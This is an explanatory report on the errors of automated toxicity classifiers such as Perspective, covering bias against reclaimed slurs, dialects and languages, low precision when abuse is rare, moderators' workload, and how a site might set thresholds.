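| Kind of harmless sentence | Example | Sentences | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity | A swear word in a complaint about the day | 100 | 2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two immigrants." | 126 | 16% |
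| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants." | 189 | 46% |
| Reclaimed slur | A writer applies a slur to themselves | 81 | 72% |
| Criticism that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | 141 | 82% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 84% |
| Hateful statement negated | "No immigrant deserves to die." | 133 | 96% |

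Perspective flagged 89.5% of the hateful sentences, so it treated criticism of hate almost the same as hate. A site that deleted flagged comments would silence many people who answer abuse. But the rates would be lower in an ordinary comment section, because the team wrote the non-hateful sentences to be as close as possible to hateful ones.

From the text alone, Perspective often can't distinguish between a slur someone uses about themselves and one used against somebody else. It flagged all 51 sentences that reclaimed one of three slurs (one racial, two homophobic), but only 4 of the 15 with "bitch" and, judging from the totals, 3 of the 15 with "queer". Overall, it flagged a larger share of reclaimed sentences (72%) than of hateful sentences containing slurs (66%), although the two sets use different slurs.

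Hartmann and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in the live service, which disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Accuracy in HateCheck was nearly the same for all seven groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%, but these figures combine hateful and harmless sentences and could hide differences in false alarms.

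### African-American English

African-American English is a dialect common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and compared the classifiers' errors across dialects.

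The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly called 46.3% of harmless African-American English tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. On the larger collection, the second classifier wrongly called 26.0% of harmless African-American English tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall rate of 6.6% doesn't show that the rate for African-American English was about four times as high. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of gap with classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

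These rates are for the researchers' own classifiers. For Perspective, Sap and colleagues give striking examples but weaker statistical evidence. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, while an African-American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 0.95. But among 100,000 random tweets, the correlation between the dialect and the TOXICITY score was only 0.056 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, which contain far more offensive language. The large gap in the example and the weak correlation in random tweets could both be explained if Perspective reacts to a few words that most tweets in the dialect don't contain. The average speaker would then see little difference, while someone who used those words often would see many false flags.

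Some of the bias comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African-American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when the workers saw the estimated dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the writer's likely race. The instructions also told them that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so part of the drop may have come from workers following the instructions rather than changing their minds.

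### Friendly profanity

Perspective wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless swearing in HateCheck, but it flagged all 18 harmless sentences with swear words in *Critical Perspectives* (2023). Both tests used a threshold of 0.5, but they used different scores. HateCheck used IDENTITY_ATTACK, which should not respond to swearing unless it is about a group, while *Critical Perspectives* used the general toxicity score. The 2023 benchmark also targets known weaknesses, so its 100% error rate is probably too high for ordinary swearing.

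Even a mild word can be enough to get harmless speech flagged. "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 0.67 for toxicity. In an earlier test that the paper cites, adding a stronger swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82.

Detoxify, a free set of models trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, has the same problem. Its developers report in Scientific American that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 0.997 and that removing "stupid" reduced the score to 0.0005. They expect some identity bias to remain even in the version they trained to limit it.

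### False alarms in the 2025 audit

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity words by comparing the scores of sentences that differed by only one word. They replaced 34 words for marginalised groups with counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". This produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

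Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most, and did so in all five tools. "Gay" added 0.24 on average, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above 0.5, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. Amazon's tool reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's tool showed the least bias overall. Words for Latinx people often scored lower than "white". The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because hateful sentences already score high and have less room to rise.

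The auditors' analysis of individual words supports this. On ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to Perspective's false alarms included "terrorist", "queer", "black" and a racial slur. On HateXplain, they included "gay", "loser" and "coward". For Google's tool, 26 of the 50 strongest words on ToxiGen referred to an identity. The tool also flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200, or 92%, compared with 39% of harmless texts in the whole dataset.

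The two auditors who coded the misses did the same for 928 false alarms.

| Reason for the false alarm | Perspective | Range across the other four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Slur used without hateful intent | 23% | 5–16% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 16% | 9–35% |
| Reply that opposes hate | 9% | 6–9% |
| Neutral mention of an identity | 6% | 15–27% |
| Harmless profanity | 6% | 2–4% |
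| Dialect | 5% | 1–7% |
| Negation | 5% | 0–2% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0% | 0–10% |
| Text hateful in the coder's view | 13% | 2–10% |

Slurs account for 23% of Perspective's false alarms and 16% of Microsoft's, but these are shares of each tool's own errors, and Microsoft's tool raised more false alarms in total. If the shares applied to HateXplain alone, slurs would have caused each tool to flag about 10% of the harmless posts (0.23 × 42.3% for Perspective and 0.16 × 61.2% for Microsoft).

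Perspective's low share for neutral identity mentions is more informative. Its overall false positive rate was also lower than most of its rivals' on both datasets, so it probably makes this mistake less often than they do. Jigsaw's work on the problem since 2017 may be the reason, although the audit can't establish that. The score changes for words like "gay" suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

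The 0% for reclaimed slurs is weaker evidence of progress because the coders saw only the text. They often could not tell whether a writer belonged to the group the slur targets, so they may have put some reclaimed slurs in the first category.

### Differences between languages

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than the same text in English. They machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. A site using a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

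Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from the translator softening insults. Italian tweets also scored higher when the team translated them into German. Nobody labelled the tweets, so the study doesn't show how many of the extra removals would have been mistakes. But summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German, and few of those can be abusive. A handful of exact scores accounted for more than 10% of the results for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. The team found no words or characters that explained it.

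In Weber and colleagues' later test on German newspaper comments, Perspective flagged only one harmless comment at a threshold of 0.8. The fault may not have lasted, or it may rarely have raised scores that high.

English comments sometimes score higher than their equivalents in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison by Ghosh and colleagues (2021) in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site that used a threshold between those scores for both languages would flag the insult only in English. In AlgorithmWatch's test, a harmless comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French.

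### Why a higher threshold doesn't spread the errors evenly

A model misses veiled threats because it relies on certain words, and for the same reason it flags harmless text that contains those words. Examples from these tests show both errors. The scores come from different versions of Perspective, so their order is only illustrative.

| Text | Harmful? | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.7 | Flagged at 0.9 |
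|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw his ass yesterday" | No | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You are great", with a swear word added | No | 0.82 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The remark about the surfer | No | 0.67 | Yes | No | No |
| "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" | No | 0.32 | No | No | No |
| An offer to keep a secret in return for obedience | Yes | 0.12 | No | No | No |

The last text, an example of blackmail from *Critical Perspectives*, is close to a veiled threat. To catch it, a site would need a threshold of about 0.1, which would also flag the four harmless texts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would clear three of those four but still flag the sentence in African-American English.

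On a whole site, a higher threshold can leave one group with most of the remaining false alarms. The 10,000 harmless comments from the start of this section might produce these results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Flagged among the 200 comments with the word | Flagged among the other 9,800 | Share of false alarms that fall on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 (60%) | 490 (5%) | 20% |
| 0.8 | 80 (40%) | 49 (0.5%) | 62% |

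Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 90% of the false alarms on ordinary comments but only a third of those on comments with the word. Someone who uses the word is 12 times as likely as other people to have a harmless comment flagged at 0.5, and 80 times as likely at 0.8.

The numbers are invented, but real tests show similar patterns. A site would typically have removed about 4.3 times more tweets in German than in English across the thresholds that Nogara and colleagues tried, and the excess was more than twice as large at a threshold of 0.7. Röttger and colleagues also tested SiftNinja, a moderation tool that flags so rarely that it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck. It flagged none of the neutral mentions, praise or harmless profanity, but it flagged 81% of the reclaimed slurs.

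## What happens to precision when abuse is rare?

Half of the comments in the 2023 test by Kumar and colleagues were toxic. If only 1% had been toxic, and Perspective's error rates had stayed the same, about 97% of its flags at a threshold of 0.7 would have been wrong.

### From error rates to precision

A tool flags abusive comments at a rate equal to its recall and harmless ones at a rate equal to its false positive rate. Its precision therefore depends on how many comments of each kind there are:

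precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In the 2023 test, Perspective had a recall of 27% and a false positive rate of 8.5% at a threshold of 0.7. At those rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 comments were abusive, it would catch 270 of them and flag about 8,440 of the 99,000 harmless comments, for a precision of 3.1% (270 ÷ 8,710). At a threshold of 0.9, it would catch 50 abusive comments and flag about 430 harmless ones, for a precision of 10.4%.

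| Attribute and threshold | Precision at 50% prevalence (the test) | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOXICITY, 0.5 | 68% | 19% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| TOXICITY, 0.7 | 76% | 26% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| TOXICITY, 0.9 | 92% | 56% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| SEVERE_TOXICITY, 0.5 | 96% | 73% | 20% | 2.3% |

Recall is the same in every column, so a site with little abuse would miss the same share of it as a site with more. Its moderators would also get far more false alarms for each abusive comment caught.

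The number of correct flags for each wrong one equals (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)). On a balanced test the second factor is 1, so a precision of 76% means 0.76 ÷ 0.24 = 3.2 correct flags for each wrong one. At 1% prevalence the second factor is 1/99, which lowers the ratio to about 0.03.

If 1% of comments are abusive, a tool needs a recall 99 times its false positive rate for half of its flags to be right. On a balanced test, where half the comments are abusive, that tool would have a precision of 99%. A tool with 96% precision on the same test would look almost as good, but at 1% prevalence its precision would be about 20%, compared with 50% for the first tool.

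### Would the error rates stay the same?

The calculation assumes that Perspective would make errors on a real site at the same rates as in the test. This is more doubtful for false positives than for missed abuse. The test used comments collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, which deliberately selected disputed material. Only 15% of the collection had scored below 0.3, where most greetings, jokes and remarks about football would presumably fall. The harmless comments in the test were therefore unusually hard to tell from abuse.

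If the false positive rate on ordinary conversation were a tenth of the measured rate, precision at 1% prevalence would be 24% at a threshold of 0.7 and 54% at 0.9. So the precision figures of 3% and 10% are probably too low for a typical comment section, though perhaps not for a forum full of angry political argument.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in a separate experiment on Reddit. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, the rules of each community and asked whether it would remove particular comments. On balanced samples, its precision was 83% and its recall 43%. They then drew new samples in which the share of removed comments matched each community's actual removal rate, which averaged 2%. Precision fell to 6.2% and recall to 29%.

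The balanced results imply a false positive rate of about 9%. Putting that rate and the new recall of 29% into the formula gives a precision of 6.3%, almost exactly the measured value. So the false positive rate seems to have stayed about the same in the second sample, while recall changed. The close match is partly luck, because the published figures are averages and the second sample covered only 62 of the original 95 communities.

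Some of these false alarms may not have been mistakes. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that a tool called Crossmod had flagged but that were still online. When moderators remove only 2% of comments, even a modest number of overlooked violations can make a tool's measured precision much lower than its true precision.

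### A random day on Twitter

To measure precision without these assumptions, researchers have to label a random sample from a real platform. This is expensive because nearly all of the labelled texts turn out to be harmless. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did it for hate speech on Twitter in *HateDay*. They started with all the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, and left out retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

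Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. A hateful tweet promotes violence against people, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a characteristic such as race, gender, religion or political affiliation. An offensive tweet contains insults, threats or swearing but doesn't target people for such a characteristic. Before starting, each team practised on batches of 100 posts until its members agreed closely enough.

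All three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets. This figure overstates how reliable the labels are, because people who label nearly everything neutral will agree most of the time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.50, which is only moderate agreement, for an expanded version of the dataset with 540,000 tweets.

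On average, 0.7% of the tweets in the original samples were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India and was 0.4% for English as a whole. These figures are slightly too low if Twitter removed some hateful tweets in the ten minutes or so before they were collected.

### How Perspective did

HateDay used Perspective's IDENTITY_ATTACK score because that score comes closest to the paper's definition of hate speech. TOXICITY is also designed to respond to insults and swearing, which the annotators had labelled offensive rather than hateful, so it would have produced more false alarms. The paper compared IDENTITY_ATTACK's average precision on three kinds of English text.

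| English test | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck's short test sentences | 95.1% |
| Existing academic datasets | 58.9% |
| Random tweets from HateDay | 10.1% |

(An appendix gives 52.9% for the academic datasets, without explaining the difference.)

Even the best available model for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. The highest F1 was 47%, for India.

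Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice. That is right for a site that wants to know how many of its flags will be correct, but it doesn't show that Perspective is worse at telling hateful tweets from other tweets than at sorting academic examples. Random scoring would have an average precision about equal to the share of texts that are hateful, which is about 0.4% for the English tweets and, according to *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), about 31% for English academic datasets. Perspective did roughly 25 times better than chance on the tweets but only twice as well as chance on the academic datasets.

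A rough calculation suggests that rarity alone could account for the drop in average precision from 58.9% to 10.1%. If the scores of hateful and other texts form two bell curves of equal width, an average precision of 58.9% at 31% prevalence corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. With the same AUC, average precision at 0.4% prevalence would be about 2%. Perspective reached 10.1%, so it probably separated hateful texts from others better in the random tweets than in the academic datasets. That makes sense because most random tweets are easy to recognise as harmless, while academic datasets contain many texts that researchers found by searching for hateful words.

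*NaijaHate*, an earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, shows the same effect within one country. Perspective's average precision was 60.2% on a sample of about 2,000 tweets that various models had scored as most likely to be hateful. Half of that sample was hateful. Average precision fell to 4.3% on 30,000 random tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful.

### Offensive posts and political hate

Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. They contain many of the same insults and swear words, so they often receive high scores. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In five samples, including those for English and the United States, they outnumbered hateful tweets among the very highest-scoring tweets.

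Suppose a site has ten offensive posts for each hateful one, and its filter flags 30% of the hateful posts and 10% of the offensive ones. For every 100 hateful posts on the site, the filter flags 30 hateful posts and 100 offensive ones. Its precision in detecting hate can't exceed about 23%, even if it never flags a neutral post. A test with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts would hide this problem if most of the non-hateful posts were neutral.

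Some neutral tweets also scored high. Many quoted hate speech. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that could have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without seeing the earlier tweets, so these apparent false alarms may be correct flags.

In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups were over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best models ranked outside the top 1%. These attacks made up as much as 66% of all hate in German, where one example translates as "Greens are vermin". In two thirds of the samples, they accounted for a larger share of real hate than of the hate in academic datasets. HateDay suggests that detectors do badly on political hate because their training data contained little of it. In support, it reports that detectors did better where the academic datasets covered roughly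 the same targets as real hate (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no clear effect.

This is suggestive, but it rests on 12 samples, and academic datasets are a poor guide to what Jigsaw used to train Perspective. A simpler explanation may be that many of Jigsaw's raters didn't think of supporting a party as an identity. A low IDENTITY_ATTACK score for "Greens are vermin" would then reflect a different definition of hate.

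The 2026 study defined hate using Twitter's policy, which doesn't list political groups as protected. Under this definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful. Perspective's average precision rose from 14.5% to 21% in Portuguese and barely changed in English, at 11%, but fell in the other six languages. It's unclear from these results whether political hate is harder to detect, because narrowing the definition also made hate rarer, which lowers average precision by itself.

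### How much would moderators have to read?

If people review every flag, the share of all posts they have to read follows from the same quantities as before:

share to review = recall × prevalence ÷ precision

In the example at the start, this gives 0.27 × 0.01 ÷ 0.031, or about 8.7% of all comments. Tonneau and colleagues calculated the review workload for HateDay using the best model for each language and country, usually Perspective. Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most places. Catching more than 80% would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. In Turkish, which Perspective doesn't officially support, even that would catch only about 40%.

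At the average prevalence of 0.7%, a moderator who reviewed the top 1% of tweets and caught 30% of the hate would read about five tweets for each hateful one. Extending the review to the top 10% and catching 80% would mean reading an average of 26 more tweets for each additional hateful one. On the day studied, 10% of tweets came to 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

A model trained on local data can make the first part of the review more efficient. In *NaijaHate*, a model trained on Nigerian tweets caught 60% of the hateful tweets in the 1% it scored highest, which is about 9,200 tweets a day. Reviewing ten times as many raised that share only to 76%. In the random sample, this meant reading 2,700 more tweets to find about eight more hateful ones.

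The 2026 study estimated the cost of human review for all eight languages. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so ranking tweets by score greatly reduced the work. Even so, if three people reviewed each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour, catching 80% of hateful tweets would require about 26,700 full-time positions and cost 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reviewer per tweet, it would cost 5.5%. These cost figures cover wages only.

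Concentrating on tweets that people see would be cheaper. Two thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the early engagement with hate. If moderators ranked tweets by both hate score and early engagement, they could prevent 80% of the engagement with hate for 7.9% of revenue, again with three reviewers. This assumes they act before many people have seen a tweet. The method would also give low priority to a threatening message that only its target reads.

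### Perspective against other models

Perspective did poorly on random tweets, but most alternatives did worse. It had higher average precision than the best open-source hate speech classifier in seven of the eight languages, and the two were nearly tied in German, at 18.8% and 19.3%. It also did better than two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, in every language and country.

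The clear exception was Nigeria, where the classifier from *NaijaHate* reached 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. That classifier had an advantage because its training labels and HateDay's shared part of their definition and instructions. Local language also matters. *NaijaHate* describes another model, trained on American posts, that gave high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you" because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

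Tests on curated data can rank the tools differently. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, used the HateXplain test set to compare Perspective with a model trained on similar data. The specialised model caught most of the hate speech, while Perspective missed most of it. But on HateDay's English tweets, a model trained on HateXplain had an average precision of 2.5%, about a quarter of Perspective's. A site that chose a tool based on Ofcom's test could easily have picked the worse one for its own comments.

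### Small samples and rarer abuse

Even samples of 20,000 tweets contained few hateful ones, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. (The Indian count would be 2.2% of the sample, which doesn't match the reported prevalence of 1.7%.) Perspective's average precision was 9.1% for Kenya, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and 10.1% for English, with a margin of 3.5 points. Small differences between countries may therefore be due to chance. All of the tweets come from one day on one platform, and the annotators judged only the text, so the results don't cover hateful images or videos.

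The samples are too small to measure recall on threats, which are rarer still. In the 2026 study, violent hate, which includes direct threats against protected groups and calls to harm them, made up one in 4,000 tweets. Threats against individuals would add to that. If one text in 400 were an explicit threat, and Perspective's THREAT attribute flagged 22% of explicit threats and 0.7% of non-threats, as it did on ThreatCore at a threshold of 0.7, its precision would be about 7%, compared with 96% on ThreatCore. Even if it flagged only 0.2% of non-threats, about the share of Telegram messages it flagged in *AMAQA*, its precision would be about 20%.

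Precision would be even lower for veiled threats. Perspective flagged them no more often than non-threats, so they would be about as rare among flagged posts as among the site's other posts.

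## How should a threshold be chosen?

A site can choose a threshold by comparing the harm of a wrong flag with the harm of a miss, which gives the lowest probability of abuse at which a comment is worth flagging. The site also has to find out how often its own comments with a given score are abusive, because Perspective's score is not the probability that a comment is abusive.

### The cost rule

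Suppose a comment has a probability *p* of being abusive. A wrong flag costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the site flags the comment, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to measure the harm of a missed threat by itself. If a flagged comment waits a few minutes for a moderator, a site might decide that missing a threat is 20 times as bad as a needless wait. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05, and the site accepts up to 20 needless waits for each extra threat it catches. If the software instead deletes suspected insults, the site might decide that a wrongful removal is four times as bad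 as a missed insult. The threshold is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, so a comment that is 75% likely to be an insult stays up.

*How to select thresholds*, a guide from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, defines the optimum threshold as the one that produces the fewest false alarms and misses combined. This treats the two errors as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5 under the cost rule. Unitary recommends a lower threshold if catching toxic content matters more than avoiding false alarms.

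Correct removals can also do harm. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that deleting toxic tweets about American politics changes which topics remain in the discussion, because people often raise some topics in toxic language. If each correct removal does harm *C*, the threshold becomes *F* ÷ (*F* + *M* − *C*). In the insult example, if a correct removal does half as much harm as a missed insult, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

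### From a score to a probability

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of comments that was half toxic. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that set, so that nine in ten comments scoring 0.9 were toxic. The odds of toxicity were 1 to 1 before scoring and 9 to 1 after, so a score of 0.9 multiplied the odds by nine. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to 9 to 99, which is a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%.

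The same calculation in reverse shows what score a site would need in order to apply the cost rule:

| Decision | Minimum probability | Score needed at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a possible threat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Delete a possible insult | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

These scores are probably too high for most sites, because the calculation assumes that a site's harmless comments are as hard to recognise as those in Jigsaw's set. But the scores show why a site can't simply use 0.05 or 0.8 as its threshold.

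Researchers have often read the score as a probability anyway. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) justified this by noting that Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression. This method uses labeled comments to fit a rising curve from the model's raw scores to the share of comments that are toxic. The curve is only reliable for comments like those used to fit it.

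The cost rule uses the probability that a comment breaks the site's policy. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* gives another common reading of the score, that 0.8 means 80% of readers would find the comment toxic. Even if that were accurate, it wouldn't be the probability the cost rule needs, because a comment that offends 40% of readers may clearly break a policy against personal insults.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective scores with human labels. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election, and drew 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators labelled the 1,000 tweets using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided. A tweet with a score of 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability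 of being labelled toxic.

The odds calculation would give the same result if about 10% of the tweets to candidates were toxic. Annotators with a strict definition of toxicity could also have produced it. One of the five annotators found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103, but by every annotator's labels, the probability that a tweet was toxic was well below Perspective's score.

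By the cost rule, a probability of 0.2 is the right cut-off when a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag. For these tweets, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.2, so a site using 0.7 as its threshold would be treating misses as much worse than wrong flags, although 0.7 looks cautious. If the site deleted tweets automatically, about four out of five of those it deleted with scores close to 0.7 would be harmless by the annotators' standard.

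Any site can repeat this by scoring its own comments, sampling evenly across the range of scores, labelling the sample by its own rules and fitting a curve that converts scores to probabilities. The threshold is the score at which the curve reaches the minimum probability from the cost rule. Vidgen and colleagues found that even a few hundred labels helped, and that the gain from adding more was already shrinking by the time they had 1,000. On held-out tweets, the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Most of that improvement probably came from correcting scores that were far too high, since giving every tweet the same low probability would also have done much better than 0.25.

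Recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help catch threats that the model ranks no higher than small talk. In the earlier example of the builder's message about the library car park, 10 of 1,000 similar-looking comments were threats. The calibrated probability is therefore 1%, and the cost rule would justify holding the message only if a missed threat were more than 99 times as bad as a needless wait.

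### Jigsaw's advice and publishers' settings

Jigsaw recommends choosing a threshold based on how the score will be used and how many moderators there are. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a software guide that reproduces the advice, Jigsaw suggests that social scientists studying harassment experiment with 0.7 or 0.9, which it describes as similar to typical moderation. For filtering machine learning training data, it recommends 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias.

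A platform with few moderators might publish comments that score below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher might review every comment but spend more time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Jigsaw advises against fully automated moderation at any threshold.

If a site holds for review only comments that score above 0.9, the queue stays short, but with comments like those in Kumar and colleagues' 2023 test, the site would publish 95% of the abuse without review.

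Coral's default threshold of 0.8 can have different consequences for a comment's writer. In the process described earlier, a score above 0.8 leads only to a warning and, if necessary, a moderator's review. But The Coral Project's technical documentation page, *talk plugin toxic comments*, describes the software as rejecting such comments. A wrong rejection harms the writer more than a wrong warning, so the threshold for rejection should be higher. By default, the plugin also skips the toxicity check if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to reply, so a slow connection can let abuse through at any threshold.

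A low threshold is justified for warnings because a mistaken one does little harm. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw was encouraged by results from the computer game League of Legends, where 92% of players warned about abusive or sexist remarks changed their behaviour. El País uses Perspective to alert commenters to problems with their language. Andrew Losowsky, the head of Coral, told Rieder and Skop that his team wanted commenters to improve their own behaviour first, and that warnings also make the use of AI more transparent.

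Jigsaw's browser extension Tune lets each reader set the threshold with a dial and hides comments that score above it. This can satisfy both readers who hate insults and those who hate censorship. But the comments remain visible to everyone else, as Rieder and Skop point out, and hiding a threat from its target doesn't make the target any safer.

### Two thresholds with review between them

A single threshold for automatic removal leaves every decision to the software, even when its score is little better than a guess. A site can instead set two thresholds, publishing comments that score below the lower one, removing those above the upper one and sending the rest to a moderator.

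The cost rule also applies to this arrangement. Suppose a review costs *R* and moderators always decide correctly. Publishing without review is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is below *R* ÷ *M*, and removing without review is cheaper when *p* is above 1 − *R* ÷ *F*. If a review costs 1, a miss 10 and a wrongful removal 20, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.95. Without moderators, the single threshold would be 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

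In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments with calibrated probabilities, 9,000 have a 1% chance of being abusive, 600 have a 30% chance, 300 have an 80% chance and 100 have a 98% chance.

| | One threshold (0.67) | Two thresholds (0.1 and 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed automatically | 400 | 100 |
| Comments sent to a moderator | 0 | 900 |
| Harmless comments removed | 62 | 2 |
| Abusive comments published | 270 | 90 |
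| Total cost | 3,940 | 1,840 |

Reviewing 9% of the comments prevents two thirds of the misses and nearly all of the wrongful removals. Moderators make mistakes, especially if they see the score and trust it, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

If the moderators can't read all 900, they should start where a wrong automatic decision would do the most harm. On a site that also removes comments automatically, these are the comments around the single threshold of 0.67. On a site that never removes comments automatically, every unread comment goes online, so moderators should start with the highest probabilities. Jigsaw's suggestion of holding comments above 0.9 suits the second kind of site.

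### A separate threshold for threats

In the two cases, the cost rule gives thresholds of 0.05 for threats and 0.8 for insults. A site that applies one threshold to every attribute treats a death threat and a rude word as equally harmful. Unitary also recommends a separate threshold for each type of content because its scores are uncalibrated and their distribution differs between types, so the same number can be strict for one type and lenient for another. Perspective's SEVERE_TOXICITY and TOXICITY scores differ in the same way.

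A site could sensibly send comments to a moderator at a low THREAT score and delete nothing on that score alone. The right threshold is hard to say, because Bruni and colleagues tested THREAT only at 0.7. To find it, a site would have to label a sample of its own comments, with many taken from the upper end of the THREAT scores because threats are rare.

Each additional attribute also adds false alarms. If six attributes each wrongly flag 1% of harmless comments, a site that acts on any of them will flag between 1% and 6% of those comments, depending on how much the flags overlap. Lowering only the threshold for threats adds fewer false alarms than lowering all six thresholds.

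Languages need separate thresholds too. Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective scores German text too high. They describe a study of ethnic insults on YouTube, by Czymara and colleagues, that used the same IDENTITY_ATTACK threshold of 0.9 in three countries. The study counted 2.7% of the French comments as insulting, 5.4% of the German ones and 6.3% of the British ones. Some of the difference between France and Germany may come from Perspective's scoring rather than from the commenters.

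### Who bears each error

The harms *F* and *M* fall on different people. A miss mainly hurts the target of the abuse, who may leave the site or, if a threat is real, be in danger. A wrong flag mainly hurts the writer, and some groups receive far more wrong flags than others. A site operator who suffers neither harm directly may give more weight to complaints, advertisers or moderators' wages.

People also disagree about the ratio. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they rated, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment extremely toxic. Participants who had been targets of toxic content had 1.5 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, while those who had witnessed it had 0.8 times the odds. A site that sets the ratio by asking its average user may therefore underestimate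 the harm to targets, who made up only 29% of the participants.

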